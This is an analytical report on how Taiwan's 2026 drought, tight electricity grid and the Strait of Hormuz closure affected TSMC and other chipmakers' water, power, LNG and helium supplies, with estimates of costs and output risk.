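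Taiwan grades water shortages by colour. Green is a warning, yellow means lower water pressure, orange means reduced supply and red means rationing. On 12 March 2026 the Water Resources Agency raised Hsinchu to yellow and began reducing mains pressure from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. It raised Taichung to green on 24 March. *WRA raises Taichung water alert to green; Hsinchu remains at yellow* (Tseng and Lee, 2026) reported that science parks in both areas had agreed to use 7% less water.

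The Water Resources Agency reported that the two Baoshan reservoirs held about 10.7 million tonnes in mid-March, 27% of their capacity. Other regions were sending Hsinchu about 240,000 tonnes of water a day. The agency also raised the amount taken from the Touqian River for public supply from 120,000 to 270,000 tonnes a day, while farms along the river saved water. Premier Cho Jung-tai expected these measures to leave 2.51 million tonnes in the reservoirs on 1 June, according to a translation of his statement that Nenni posted in *Taiwan Urgent Water Situation Alert! Chief Water Resources Officer*.

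To fall from 10.7 to 2.5 million tonnes in 75 days, the reservoirs would lose about 110,000 tonnes a day. Without the 240,000 tonnes a day from other regions, they would lose roughly 350,000 a day and run dry in about a month, around mid-April. The extra river water also made the reservoirs last longer. Even with this help, Cho forecast that they would be only about 6% full at the start of June, not far above their level in May 2021.

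Farmers gave up water again, though they lost less than in 2021. Farms in Hsinchu and Miaoli alternated three days of irrigation with three days without, which the agriculture ministry expected to save up to 30%. The ministry sent tankers to paddies at the far ends of the canals and gave farmers more time to apply to switch from rice to other grains. Asked whether farmers would have to leave fields fallow, Chen said only that the ministry would rely on a range of measures.

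TSMC's visible sacrifices were smaller. It replaced metal cutlery in its canteens with disposable plastic, closed a swimming pool and restricted use of the gym showers, according to Culpium's *Washed Wafers vs Washed Cutlery, TSMC Braces for Drought*. It also recycled more wastewater in Hsinchu and said it expected no substantial effect on its operations. Culpium doubted that these measures would reduce TSMC's water use much.

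Spring rain ended the emergency in the north. By 20 May both Baoshan reservoirs were full, and on 26 May the Water Resources Agency returned Hsinchu and Taichung to normal, according to Washinmura's *May Rainfall Boosts Reservoir Levels* (2026). But the south was still dry. The Zengwen reservoir was only 12% full on 20 May, according to the agency. The southern city of Tainan matters more than Hsinchu for today's AI chips, because TSMC makes most of its N5 and N3 wafers there.

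TSMC's Wei had also been worried. At the opening of a science park in southern Taiwan on 12 June, in heavy rain, he recalled what he had been thinking a month earlier: "What should we do about water? Should we start using water trucks?" (AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026)). The remark is more candid than anything TSMC told investors at the time, and it suggests that the company was still only considering trucks in May.

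The southern reservoirs recovered in June 2026. Rain from 4 to 15 June was expected to add about 590 million tonnes of water to reservoirs across the island (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *台湾全土のダムに6億トン近く流入の見込み 南部主要ダムの貯水率回復*). Three typhoons brought more rain later in the year. By 9 November the Baoshan reservoirs were full again, and officials expected normal supply in the north until at least January 2027 (林, 2026, *3颱豐沛雨量助攻！北部3大水庫蓄水率衝破100％ 可穩定供水到明年1月*).

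No fab is known to have cut output in 2026. TSMC's high-performance computing revenue grew throughout the year, and the shortage of N3 wafers had causes other than the drought.

Better preparation explains part of this. Rainfall at the Baoshan reservoirs was 60–80% of its level in the 2021 drought, according to the Taipei Times, yet the reservoirs stayed much fuller. In the south, the Zengwen and Wushantou reservoirs held at least a third more water in April than in 2021 or 2023. Officials credited dredging, extra storage and better irrigation works, the Taipei Times reported. Between the previous June and late March, the agency saved or moved 810 million tonnes of water, about six times what TSMC uses in a year.

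Luck also helped in 2026. The 2021 drought had followed a year without a typhoon, and rain came to Hsinchu earlier in 2026 than in 2021. If it had not come until June, the reservoirs there might have fallen almost as low as in 2021.

### How much output a drought could cost

TSMC has estimated that a once-in-a-decade drought would cost it 0.7–1.1% of a year's revenue. At its 2025 revenue of $122 billion, that would be $0.9–1.3 billion, or three to four days of production. Nothing TSMC reported in 2021 or 2026 suggests a loss that large. Taiwan had serious droughts in 2021, 2023 and 2026, so they seem to come more often than once a decade. But even if each had cost TSMC 1.1% of a year's revenue, the average loss from 2021 to 2026 would be only about 0.6% a year.

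The credit-rating firm S&P estimated a much larger loss, with poor water management potentially lowering TSMC's output in 2030 by about 10%. If output fell in proportion to water, the 17% cut planned in 2021 would have to last seven months to cause a loss that large. Taiwan's dry season runs from November to April, so this would require the rainy season to fail and then no water to be trucked in or transferred from other regions.

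In a real shortage, chip output might not fall in proportion to the water supply. A fab without enough rinse water would have to stop some of its lines and would lose the wafers that were in the middle of a step, because it can't run at 83% speed with every wafer a little dirtier. But TSMC could keep its most valuable lines running, so accelerators would probably be among the last chips affected.

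S&P's number is more plausible as an estimate of how much a lack of water could limit TSMC's expansion. If TSMC could not get enough water for its planned fabs, its output in 2030 would be lower even without a drought. That risk depends on how quickly Taiwan adds new water supplies.

### Reclaimed water, desalination and pipelines

TSMC opened a reclaimed-water plant in the Southern Taiwan Science Park in 2022. TSMC says it was the first private plant of its kind in Taiwan and the first anywhere to supply reclaimed water for chipmaking. Its fabs in the park have also used reclaimed water from the Yongkang plant since 2022 and the Anping plant since 2023. By the end of 2024, the fabs in Tainan had used more than 19 million tonnes from these plants.

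In 2021 Taiwan's government said it would finish 11 water-recycling plants by the end of 2026, in cities including Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan.

| Supply | Tonnes a day | Relative to TSMC's 2024 use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's own plant in Tainan, expected by 2026 | up to 36,000 | 10% | Huang |
| All reclaimed water used by TSMC in Tainan, 2024 | 67,000 | 19% | TSMC |
| Transfers to Hsinchu, March 2026 | 240,000 | 68% | Nenni |
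| Eleven government recycling plants, planned for the end of 2026 | up to 289,000 | 82% | Taipei Times |

Reclaimed water is especially useful in a drought because people keep producing wastewater when it doesn't rain. Strict rationing would reduce the flow of wastewater, but much less than a dry winter reduces a river's flow.

Desalination doesn't depend on rain. The government is planning plants in Hsinchu and Tainan, each meant to produce about 100,000 tonnes of water a day. Neither was ready for the 2026 drought, and in March the Water Resources Agency said it wanted to speed up construction.

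A modern desalination plant uses roughly 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per tonne of fresh water, so a plant of the planned size would draw about 17 megawatts on average. Desalinating all the water that TSMC used in 2024 would take about 0.5 billion kWh a year. TSMC used 5.78 billion kWh of renewable electricity alone in 2025, so desalination would be a minor addition to its demand. Reclaiming wastewater takes less electricity because wastewater is far less salty than seawater. Construction time is a bigger obstacle than power for both desalination and reclamation.

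Pipelines can carry water from a wet region to a dry one, as they did for Hsinchu in 2026. In June, President Lai Ching-te said the government had nearly completed its plans to link the island's reservoirs, but six of the 16 main pipelines were still under construction (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026)). By October, the agency hoped to finish the network within two to three years (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan aims to finish water pipeline network in 2-3 years* (2026)). But pipelines add little to the total water supply, so they would help much less in a drought across the whole island.

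TSMC wants reclaimed water to make up 60% of its supply by 2030. If its total use keeps growing at 13% a year, as it did in 2024, it will need about 270 million tonnes in 2030. At 60% reclaimed water, it would take about 108 million tonnes from city supplies, almost exactly the same as in 2024. If the reclaimed share stays at 18%, it will need more than 220 million tonnes of city water, twice as much as in 2024.

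The guess of 13% growth may be too high, since 2023 was a weak year and some new fabs will be abroad. The target will still be difficult to reach, because the reclaimed share rose by one percentage point in 2025 and would have to rise by more than eight points a year from then on.

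## Taiwan's electricity grid and the growth of its fabs

Taiwan's chip industry uses about 17% of the island's electricity, and Taipower, the state-owned power company, expects the share to reach 30% by 2035. Blackouts have done chipmakers little visible harm so far, and no chipmaker has publicly blamed the grid for delaying a fab in Taiwan. But electricity supply will be tightest in 2028 and 2029, when most of the chipmaking capacity TSMC is paying for in 2026 should arrive.

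### What uses the power in a fab

Process machines use about half of a fab's electricity and lighting only about 2.5%, according to *TSMC’s renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan’s AI chip advantage at risk*, an Eco-Business article by Chia-Wei Chao of the Taiwan Climate Action Network. Much of the rest runs the cleanroom's fans and the chillers. Nearly all the electricity that the machines and fans use turns into heat, which the chillers remove.

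EUV machines use more power than any other tool in the fab. Very little of the laser's energy becomes EUV light, and each mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% of that light is left after ten mirrors. Etching and deposition machines mostly work in a vacuum, and their pumps rarely stop. Scrubbers destroy the harmful exhaust gases at 700–1,000 °C, and fabs used to keep spare scrubbers just as hot in case one failed. TSMC now has 2,444 scrubbers that use less power on standby. This saves 85 million kWh a year, about 0.3% of the company's electricity, according to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*.

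Newer nodes need more electricity per wafer because the wafers have more layers and more of those layers need EUV. TSMC's average use per wafer layer rose from 25.9 kWh in 2021 to 40.5 kWh in 2023, then fell to 34.7 kWh in 2025. The jump in 2023 came while N3 production was growing and demand for other chips was weak, so underused fabs probably explain part of it, as they do for water. Fabs also become more efficient with practice. N3 fabs made 50% more per kWh in what TSMC counts as the second year of production than in the first. N2 will probably push the average up again.

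S&P used the 2023 figure in a widely quoted report on TSMC. In *TSMC’s Growing Electricity Demand Could Stress Credit In 2030 Warns S&P*, Zafar gave 40.5 kWh as the electricity needed for a whole wafer, but that figure is for a single layer. At 40.5 kWh per wafer, the electricity TSMC used in 2023 would have been enough for more than 500 million wafers, but the company sold about 12 million. A 5 nm wafer with 80 layers takes about 2,800 kWh.

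### Making an accelerator and running it

Making a wafer takes 2,800 kWh and yields 13 or 14 working B200s, so the logic in each one takes about 200 kWh. A B200 draws about one kilowatt at full power, so it uses that much electricity in nine days and about 8,800 kWh in a year. Advanced layers probably need more electricity than TSMC's average, and the HBM and packaging need electricity too. But even if making the chip took ten times as much electricity, the chip would use more than that in three months at full power.

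Making AI logic chips uses little of Taiwan's electricity. TSMC makes roughly 2 million N3 wafers a year, and Chiam and colleagues expected just under 60% of them to go to AI in 2026. At 2,800 kWh each, those wafers need about 3.3 billion kWh, or a little over 1% of Taiwan's electricity. If N3 layers take twice the average amount of electricity, the share is still only 2–3%. The data centres that run the chips need far more, but most of them are in other countries.

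### Voltage dips and blackouts

A fab can lose wafers in a power disturbance too short for most people to notice. If the voltage halves for a tenth of a second, relays can open and control computers can reset. An etching machine that stops partway leaves a trench at the wrong depth, and a wafer stuck in an oven bakes for too long. When pumps slow down, gas and particles can flow back into a vacuum chamber. Even if the grid recovers within a second, engineers may need hours or days to restart the machines and check the wafers.

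Under the industry standard SEMI F47, machines should keep working if the voltage falls to half its normal level for a fifth of a second. Fabs also protect critical equipment with batteries or flywheels, and keep diesel generators for safety systems. They can't easily back up everything, since a large fab uses as much power as a small city.

The damage from a voltage dip depends on how many wafers are at a delicate step. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so if a dip spoiled 1% of the wafers in progress, the fab would lose about one day's output.

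Taiwan had large blackouts in 2021 and 2022. On 13 May 2021 a fault at a substation in Kaohsiung cut off much of the Hsinta power station, and Taipower began rolling blackouts. It did so again four days later, when demand was high and the drought had reduced hydroelectric output. On 3 March 2022 a mistake during maintenance at Hsinta cut power to about 5.5 million customers. TSMC reported brief voltage dips at some fabs in these outages, but no serious loss of production. As in the drought, rising revenue could have hidden small losses.

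More power stations would not have prevented the faults of 13 May and 3 March, because a grid with plenty of generating capacity can still fail when one substation does. Taiwan's spare generating capacity had been improving. Taipower's operating reserve, the spare capacity it has on a given day, fell below 6% on 104 days in 2017, but on no more than 17 days in any year from 2020 to 2023, the Taipei Times reported.

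### How much TSMC uses, and two forecasts of 24%

TSMC's Taiwanese fabs used about 25.8 billion kWh in 2025, about 9% of Taiwan's electricity. This estimate is based on the 2.94 billion kWh of renewable electricity they used, which TSMC says was 11.4% of their total. Worldwide, TSMC's fabs used 28.8 billion kWh in 2025, up from 25.5 billion in 2024. People often equate the 2024 figure with about 9% of Taiwan's electricity, but it includes fabs outside Taiwan, so TSMC's share that year was slightly lower.

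In 2024 S&P predicted that TSMC alone would use 23.7% of Taiwan's electricity in 2030, up from 8.4% in 2023, according to the Taipei Times. Taipower's 2026 forecast for 2030 was almost the same, at 24%, but it covered the whole chip industry.

Press reports also garbled the units in S&P's forecast. Data Center Dynamics wrote that TSMC's consumption would reach "794GW" in 2030, but Taiwan's power stations had a total capacity of only 66.7 GW in 2024, according to the EIA's *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026). The unit can't be GWh either, because TSMC now uses 794 GWh in about ten days. TSMC publishes its energy use in units of 100 GWh, so S&P almost certainly meant 794 of those units, or 79.4 billion kWh. That would also be 24% of Taiwan's electricity in 2030.

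S&P's 24% now looks too high for TSMC alone. S&P assumed that wafer shipments would grow by 90% from 2023 to 2030. For growth of 50%, it projected only 41.8 billion kWh, about 12–13% of Taiwan's total. TSMC's electricity use per layer had also just peaked when S&P was writing, and has since fallen by 14%.

Chao, in *TCAN Welcomes TSMC’s More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway*, estimates that TSMC's Taiwanese fabs will use about 40 billion kWh in 2030, which is close to S&P's lower figure. That is half of the 80 billion kWh that Taipower expects the chip industry to use, in line with TSMC's current share of about half of the industry's electricity. Because Chao's estimate relies on Taipower's forecast, it can't confirm that forecast.

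### Chips and the growth in demand

TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026) gives Taipower's estimates of the chip industry's electricity use and its share of the national total. The peak loads come from a presentation by Taipower's chairman, Tseng Wen-sheng, as summarised in SemiVision Research's *Taiwan’s Next Semiconductor Bottleneck Is Not Silicon. It Is Power*. Dividing the industry's use by its share gives the national total that Taipower's estimates imply.

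| Year | Chip industry, billion kWh | Share of Taiwan's total | Implied total, billion kWh | Chip industry's peak load | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 | 17% | 306 | 7.0 GW | TrendForce; SemiVision Research |
| 2030 | 80 | 24% | 333 | 10.7 GW | TrendForce; SemiVision Research |
| 2035 | 110 | 30% | 367 | 14.6 GW | TrendForce; SemiVision Research |

By these figures, Taiwan's electricity demand grows by 61 billion kWh from 2026 to 2035, with chipmaking accounting for 58 billion of that and all other users for only 3 billion.

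But the total for 2026 is probably too high. Taiwan generated 286 billion kWh in 2024, according to the EIA, and consumption fell by 0.3% in 2025. Reaching 306 billion kWh in 2026 would require an increase of about 7%. If demand instead grows by 2.5% a year from 2025, as the economics ministry forecast in June 2026, it will be about 292 billion kWh in 2026 and 365 billion in 2035. Chips would then account for about four-fifths of the growth.

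Taipower expects the chip industry's electricity use to grow by about 11% a year until 2030 and by 6–7% a year after that. According to TrendForce, fabs usually take two to three years to build, whereas large power stations often take more than ten. Much of the new demand will therefore arrive before power stations that are still being planned can start operating.

New demand is also very concentrated. The Southern Taiwan Science Park in Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its N3 wafers, covers 11 square kilometres and could need about 4 GW by 2035, or 8% of Taiwan's electricity. The park could run short of substations or transmission lines even if Taiwan as a whole had power to spare.

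### A narrow margin in 2028 and 2029

The economics ministry plans to add almost 26 GW of mostly gas-fired generating capacity by 2035, though some of it will replace older plants. Taipower expected four large gas units at its Hsinta and Taichung power stations to start operating in 2026.

The government expects Taiwan's reserve margin, its spare capacity as a share of peak demand, to shrink to 8.0% in 2028 and 7.1% in 2029. The 2029 figure is for the night, when solar panels produce no power and fabs use almost as much as they do by day. Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth* reported that the 2029 margin would be about 3 GW, and that new plants should lift the margin above 20% from 2031.

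Three gigawatts is the output of about two and a half large gas units, so delays to three units could use up the whole margin. Faster growth in demand could also shrink it. The government has said it may raise its growth forecast above 2.5% a year. One extra percentage point of growth a year from 2027 to 2029 would add about 1.3 GW to peak demand and cut the margin to about 4%.

Delays are quite likely. In 2024 Tseng warned that gas turbines had become a "seller's market" because many countries were replacing coal with gas. He also cited staff shortages at Taipower, environmental assessments, local permits and residents' opposition, according to the Taipei Times. Taipower now wants chipmakers and data centre companies to favour cities that accept power stations.

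If electricity supply fell short, the government would probably protect fabs, as it did in the droughts by cutting irrigation. But this would be harder with electricity, which has no obvious equivalent to cut. By 2030 the chip industry will use about 24% of Taiwan's electricity. If the government exempted the industry from cuts during a 5% shortfall, everyone else would have to use 6.6% less.

### Nuclear power and renewables

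Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor, the second unit of the Maanshan plant, in May 2025. Nuclear power supplied 10% of Taiwan's electricity in 2021 and 4% in 2024. The Democratic Progressive Party, which has governed since 2016, had promised to phase out nuclear power and did so by letting each reactor's 40-year licence expire. Days before the last reactor closed, the opposition-controlled legislature changed the law to allow 20-year extensions.

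Taipower applied to restart Maanshan in March 2026. The regulator finished reviewing the restart plan in September, but Taipower still has to complete safety inspections and submit another report. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, has said the plant could return as soon as 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026).

In a referendum on 28 November 2026, about 62% of voters backed nuclear power and an end to the phase-out. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) noted that the result does not authorise a restart. The cabinet responded to the vote by promising to speed up renewable energy. Voters had already struck the phase-out from the law in 2018, but two months later the economics minister ruled out any extensions or restarts.

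The two Maanshan reactors could generate about 15 billion kWh a year, roughly a quarter of the extra electricity that chips will need by 2035. They would run at night too, supplying about 1.7 GW on average, which would raise the margin in 2029 by more than half. The ministry left them out of its plan because it had no restart date, so a restart in 2028 would add to the planned supply. A later date seems more likely because so many steps remain.

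Renewable energy has grown more slowly than the government hoped. It supplied about 12% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, and the government has stopped setting targets as a percentage of generation. It now aims for 31.2 GW of solar power and almost 11 GW of offshore wind by 2030, but several wind developers have cancelled contracts or fallen behind schedule. Solar power also needs batteries to supply fabs at night.

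Slow growth in renewables threatens TSMC's climate targets more directly than its output. TSMC wants 60% of its electricity worldwide to be renewable by 2030, up from 20.1% in 2025. Chao estimates that TSMC could fall about 8 billion kWh short of that goal in Taiwan. Customers with their own climate targets may object, but fabs can still run on electricity from gas and coal.

### Prices and the new energy law

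Electricity prices matter less to TSMC than to most manufacturers. The company says saving 900 million kWh in 2025 cut its costs by NT$3.85 billion, so it pays about NT$4.3 per kWh. At that price, electricity for its Taiwanese fabs costs about US$3.5 billion a year, just under 3% of its revenue.

The government has kept electricity prices unchanged through December 2026, although the war in the Middle East has made gas more expensive. In August, Taipower estimated that its fuel costs would rise by more than NT$120 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). If Taipower recovered all of this by raising every customer's price by the same percentage, prices would rise by about 13%, and TSMC would pay an extra $0.4 billion a year.

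Large users will probably have to pay more than an equal share, as Huang (2026) reported in November in *Subsidies pave the way as cheap cells squeeze Taiwan's energy storage players*. If industrial customers covered the whole increase, TSMC would pay about $0.7 billion more, only 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. The freeze may be worse for chipmakers in the long run, because Taipower has to pay for new power stations and transmission lines and had accumulated losses of NT$367 billion by May 2026.

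The government also wants large users to provide some of their own power. A draft law discussed in July 2026 would have required users above a threshold, initially 5 MW, to install both generation and storage. More than 700 companies exceed 5 MW. The milder version that the legislature passed on 21 August applies only to new or expanded sites and lets them choose between generation and storage, according to 鉅亨網's *AI吃電大戶皮繃緊了！能管法三讀通過 新設AIDC要自備電力或儲能* (2026). The ministry has not yet written the detailed rules.

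The law does not apply to existing fabs but will probably cover many of TSMC's future ones. Its effect depends on how much equipment the rules require. Batteries are fairly quick to install and could reduce a fab's demand on the grid in the evening, when supply is tightest, but they generate no electricity. A gas generator would add to supply, but the fab's owner would face the same turbine shortage and slow permitting as Taipower.

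### Whether power has delayed a fab

The public record contains no clear case of a lack of electricity delaying a Taiwanese fab. TSMC dropped a planned expansion at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, in 2023 because residents opposed giving up their land. In June 2026 the economics ministry said that chipmakers' delayed expansion plans were starting to go ahead, which would raise demand for power. Eco-Business did not attribute the delays to a lack of power.

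A power shortage could still have influenced where chipmakers built, or delayed a project by a few months, without anyone announcing it. TSMC's Wei said in January that he worried about Taiwan's electricity, and TrendForce warns that individual sites may face connection delays if local substations are full. But TSMC has many fabs under construction in Taiwan, so any such delays have not stopped its expansion.

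Data centres have had more trouble getting electricity. Since 2023 Taipower has refused to supply new ones that need more than 5 MW in Taoyuan and areas further north, where demand exceeds local generation. In 2026 Kung said that the grid was still tight north of Hsinchu and that large AI data centres there could face restrictions, the Taipei Times reported. He expected fewer problems in central and southern Taiwan, where TSMC is building many of its new fabs.

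Moving a data centre south is fairly easy because its users can reach it over optical fibre, but moving a fab away from its engineers and suppliers is much harder. Tseng has suggested moving some chip testing closer to power stations instead, especially burn-in, which runs finished chips hot for hours to find weak ones. Data centres will probably remain a smaller burden on the grid than fabs. The ministry has identified 1.1–1.2 GW of demand from AI data centres through 2035, while Taipower expects the chip industry's peak load to grow by 7.6 GW.

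## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Most of Taiwan's fuel comes by sea. In 2025, LNG supplied about 48% of the island's electricity, and a third of that LNG came from Qatar. A war that began in late February 2026 cut off most of Qatar's exports for months and threatened Taiwan's supply of helium, which fabs use for cooling. Taiwan found other sources of LNG and helium at a cost of several billion dollars, and no large chipmaker is known to have lost output.

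### From the first strikes to December

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Qatar produces liquefied natural gas (LNG) at its Ras Laffan complex and ships almost all of it by tanker through the strait. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran's retaliation damaged Ras Laffan and closed the strait to most traffic.

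The damage to Qatar's gas exports will outlast the closure. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, reports that Qatar lost about 17% of its LNG export capacity and that repairs could take three to five years. The state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure on some long-term contracts, which excuses a supplier from delivering when events outside its control prevent it. CPC, Taiwan's state oil company and only LNG importer, signed a 27-year contract with QatarEnergy in 2024. Taiwan had been buying more of its gas on long contracts to protect itself from price swings.

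In June the United States and Iran moved towards an agreement to reopen the strait. CPC then expected Qatari gas to reach Taiwan from early September, as Liu (2026) reported in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*. But attacks on ships disrupted traffic again before the end of the month. After an attack on one of its tankers in early July, Qatar sent no LNG through the strait for more than three weeks, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks* (2026). By late July the fighting had spread to the Red Sea, through which Taiwanese companies had been rerouting crude oil.

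Qatar's LNG exports recovered in the autumn, although many ships sailed with their tracking signals off. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Qatari LNG Exports Set for Busiest Month Despited Increase in Insurance Costs* (2026) reported that 21 LNG tankers docked at Ras Laffan in September, 35 in October and 36 in roughly the first 25 days of November. In early December Qatar was loading about two cargoes a day, two-thirds of the pre-war rate. On 7 December a projectile set a Qatari LNG tanker on fire in the strait (gCaptain, *Qatari LNG Tanker Attack Threatens Recovery in Exports*, 2026).

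Estimates of the recovery differ. If two cargoes a day is two-thirds of normal, Qatar used to load about three a day, and November's rate of 1.4 was just under half of that. Analysts quoted by Maritime Logistics Professional put exports at about 40% of the pre-war level. Smaller ships could explain some of the gap. Even if the strait were safe, Qatar could export only about 83% of what it did before the war until it repairs Ras Laffan.

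### A third of the gas, and twelve days in the tanks

Qatar supplied 33.7% of Taiwan's LNG in 2025, Australia 33.5% and the United States 9.9%, according to Simorre. Since LNG generated 48% of Taiwan's electricity, Qatar's share was equivalent to about 16% of the island's power supply.

Taiwan keeps little gas in reserve. *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS about two months into the war, puts the LNG reserve at 12 days of consumption, though others put it at 11. Taiwan has 40 days of coal and 140 days of crude oil. LNG is harder to store than coal because it has to stay at about −162 °C in insulated tanks, and some of it boils off every day. The law requires 14 days of storage by 2027, and CPC and Taipower are building more terminals and tanks to comply.

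The reserve lasts longer than 12 days if only some of the supply stops. If Taiwan has *S* days of gas in its tanks and loses a share *f* of its deliveries, it can keep using gas at the normal rate for

days until empty = *S* ÷ *f*

Taiwan had 11 or 12 days of gas in storage and lost 34% of its deliveries, so the stored gas could cover the shortfall for 32–35 days. Tankers that had already left the Gulf were also still on their way, and the voyage takes about two weeks. Taiwan therefore had more than a month to find other gas, although it could not safely have waited until its storage tanks were empty.

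### Replacing Qatar's gas

CPC took gas cargoes from producers in the United States, Australia and elsewhere, including some meant for Japan and South Korea. By 9 March economics minister Kung Ming-hsin had announced that the government had arranged 20 shipments. By early April the government had secured enough gas for April and May and was completing the schedule for June. Most of the replacement gas for June came from outside the Middle East, according to the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES.

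Japan and South Korea seem to have cooperated. CSIS reports that CPC negotiated "mutual assistance" with buyers in both. Simorre points out that the two countries have good relations with Taiwan and want its chip factories to keep running.

CPC also had to buy single cargoes at the current price on the spot market, where prices reached their highest level in nearly three years. War-risk insurance for Gulf shipments rose too, from about 0.25% of a ship's value at the start of the year to as much as 5%. Maritime Logistics Professional reported that this could add $2.5–12.5 million to one voyage by a modern tanker. The buyer usually bears that cost when gas is scarce.

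Coal played a smaller part. The government first said it did not need to burn more coal, then in early April asked for a temporary increase at the Mailiao coal plant. It also had two closed coal units at Hsinta in reserve, totalling 2.1 GW. Qatar's gas had generated about 46 billion kWh a year, or 5.2 GW on average, so even at full power the two units could have replaced only 40% of that output.

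Taiwan seems to have replaced most of the missing gas with gas from other sources. Gas-fired plants produced 50.4% of the electricity Taipower itself generated in the first half of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. That is close to the 48% share for the whole island in 2025, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because private companies also generate power. Unlike other Asian governments, Taiwan's did not ask people to use less energy.

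### What it cost, and who paid

CPC sells much of its gas to Taipower. The government's freeze on electricity prices, first announced in March for six months, kept most of the increase in costs from reaching electricity customers.

CPC raised its gas price for power stations by 41.58% in April. Focus Taiwan reported that this added NT$10 billion to Taipower's generation costs compared with March and left the company with a pre-tax loss of NT$4.7 billion for the month. Around the start of July, when the strait seemed to be reopening, CPC cut the price by 4.72%, according to TaiwanPlus' *Hormuz Strait Peace Lets CPC Trim Taipower's Natural Gas Price*. Focus Taiwan's *Natural gas prices to consumers, industry to remain unchanged* (2026) reported that CPC raised the price by 5.83% in September, more than reversing that cut.

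Taipower had expected the war to cost it $2.8–2.9 billion in 2026. By August its estimate was about a third higher.

| Who bears the cost | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | $0.6 billion | Extra spending on spot LNG, as of about late April | CSIS |
| CPC | $6.5 billion | Extra cost of oil and gas expected by June or July | Simorre |
| Taipower | NT$42 billion ($1.3 billion) | Rise in fuel costs, first half of 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
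| Taipower | more than NT$120 billion ($3.8 billion) | Rise in fuel costs expected for all of 2026 | Focus Taiwan |

Adding these up would count some costs twice, because part of what CPC pays for gas reappears in Taipower's fuel bill. Some of CPC's costs also come from keeping petrol cheap, which is unrelated to fabs.

Early reports of CPC's losses are hard to reconcile. A ministry official said on 18 March that CPC had absorbed about NT$3.3 billion in fuel costs in two weeks (Focus Taiwan, *CPC absorbs NT$3.3 billion in fuel costs amid Middle East tensions*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, *Taiwan freezes gas prices, leaves state oil firm CPC gutted* (Bruyas, 2026) put the total at more than NT$90.6 billion, exceeding CPC's net worth. The two figures probably cover different things, since CPC would otherwise have lost over NT$4 billion a day between the two reports.

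The state will have to put new money into Taipower and CPC. Simorre describes a plan to give CPC $11 billion of new capital over four years. In September the cabinet proposed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. Business groups supported the subsidies, but some scholars objected that taxpayers should not have to pay for them, Focus Taiwan reported in *Business groups back Taipower, CPC subsidies; scholars dissent* (2026).

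Chipmakers were among the main beneficiaries. They use 17% of Taiwan's electricity, so their proportional share of Taipower's extra fuel costs in 2026 would be about $0.6 billion, or about two days of TSMC's revenue.

### Helium

Some natural gas fields also contain helium. When a plant cools the gas to −162 °C to make LNG, the methane liquefies but the helium remains a gas, so the plant can collect it. Qatar does this at Ras Laffan, where most helium production stops when LNG production stops.

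Fabs use helium mainly to control the temperature of wafers. Etching heats a wafer, and in a vacuum there is no air to carry the heat away, so the machine feeds a little helium into the narrow gap between the wafer and its cooled holder. Helium conducts heat much better than most gases and doesn't react with the wafer. Engineers also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers by spraying it around the seals and checking whether any gets inside. Helium has no practical substitute on a large scale.

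Helium is difficult to stockpile. It turns liquid only at about −269 °C, and even in a very well insulated container it slowly warms and boils. After a month or two the container has to release gas to keep the pressure down. Helium keeps longer underground, but few places have suitable caverns. Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main suppliers, has underground storage in Europe and planned to draw on it in 2026. Wu Chih-yi, who heads the staff of Taiwan's chip industry association, has called for a national helium reserve like the one for oil.

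Qatar supplied about 86% of Taiwan's helium imports in 2025 by Simorre's count from customs data, or 88% by another count. China, the United States and Russia each supplied 3–6%. The strikes on Ras Laffan removed about 14% of Qatar's helium exports, and the closure of the strait held up much of the rest.

TSMC was better prepared than most of its smaller rivals. It expanded its helium recycling after a shortage in 2021, and Simorre reports that it now recovers up to 80–90% of the helium it uses. A fab that recovers 85% has to buy only 15 litres for every 100 it uses. If it normally buys 86% of its helium from Qatar and those deliveries stop, it is short by about 13 litres, compared with 86 litres for a fab that recycles nothing.

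Recycling also reduces the effect of higher prices. The price of helium nearly doubled in some cases, but a fab that recycles 80–90% of its helium has to buy only the remaining 10–20%, so the increase adds only 10–20% as much to its cost per wafer as it would without recycling. Helium is also a very small part of the cost of an AI chip.

Smaller companies that make older, cheaper chips often have no recycling equipment. Liu Pei-Chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research told Simorre that these firms were waiting longer for deliveries and that, in some cases, helium prices were reducing their margins. People in the industry expected manufacturers to favour their most valuable customers in a long crisis, so that makers of cars and consumer electronics would run short of chips before AI companies did.

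### What the forecasters expected

In March 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics said the war would inevitably disrupt chip production if it lasted. Others thought Taiwan's fabs would be in trouble within weeks.

The war continued, but TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen "no significant impact at this stage". The Taiwanese branch of SEMI, an association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, said helium from countries such as the United States and Canada had helped fabs avoid shutdowns.

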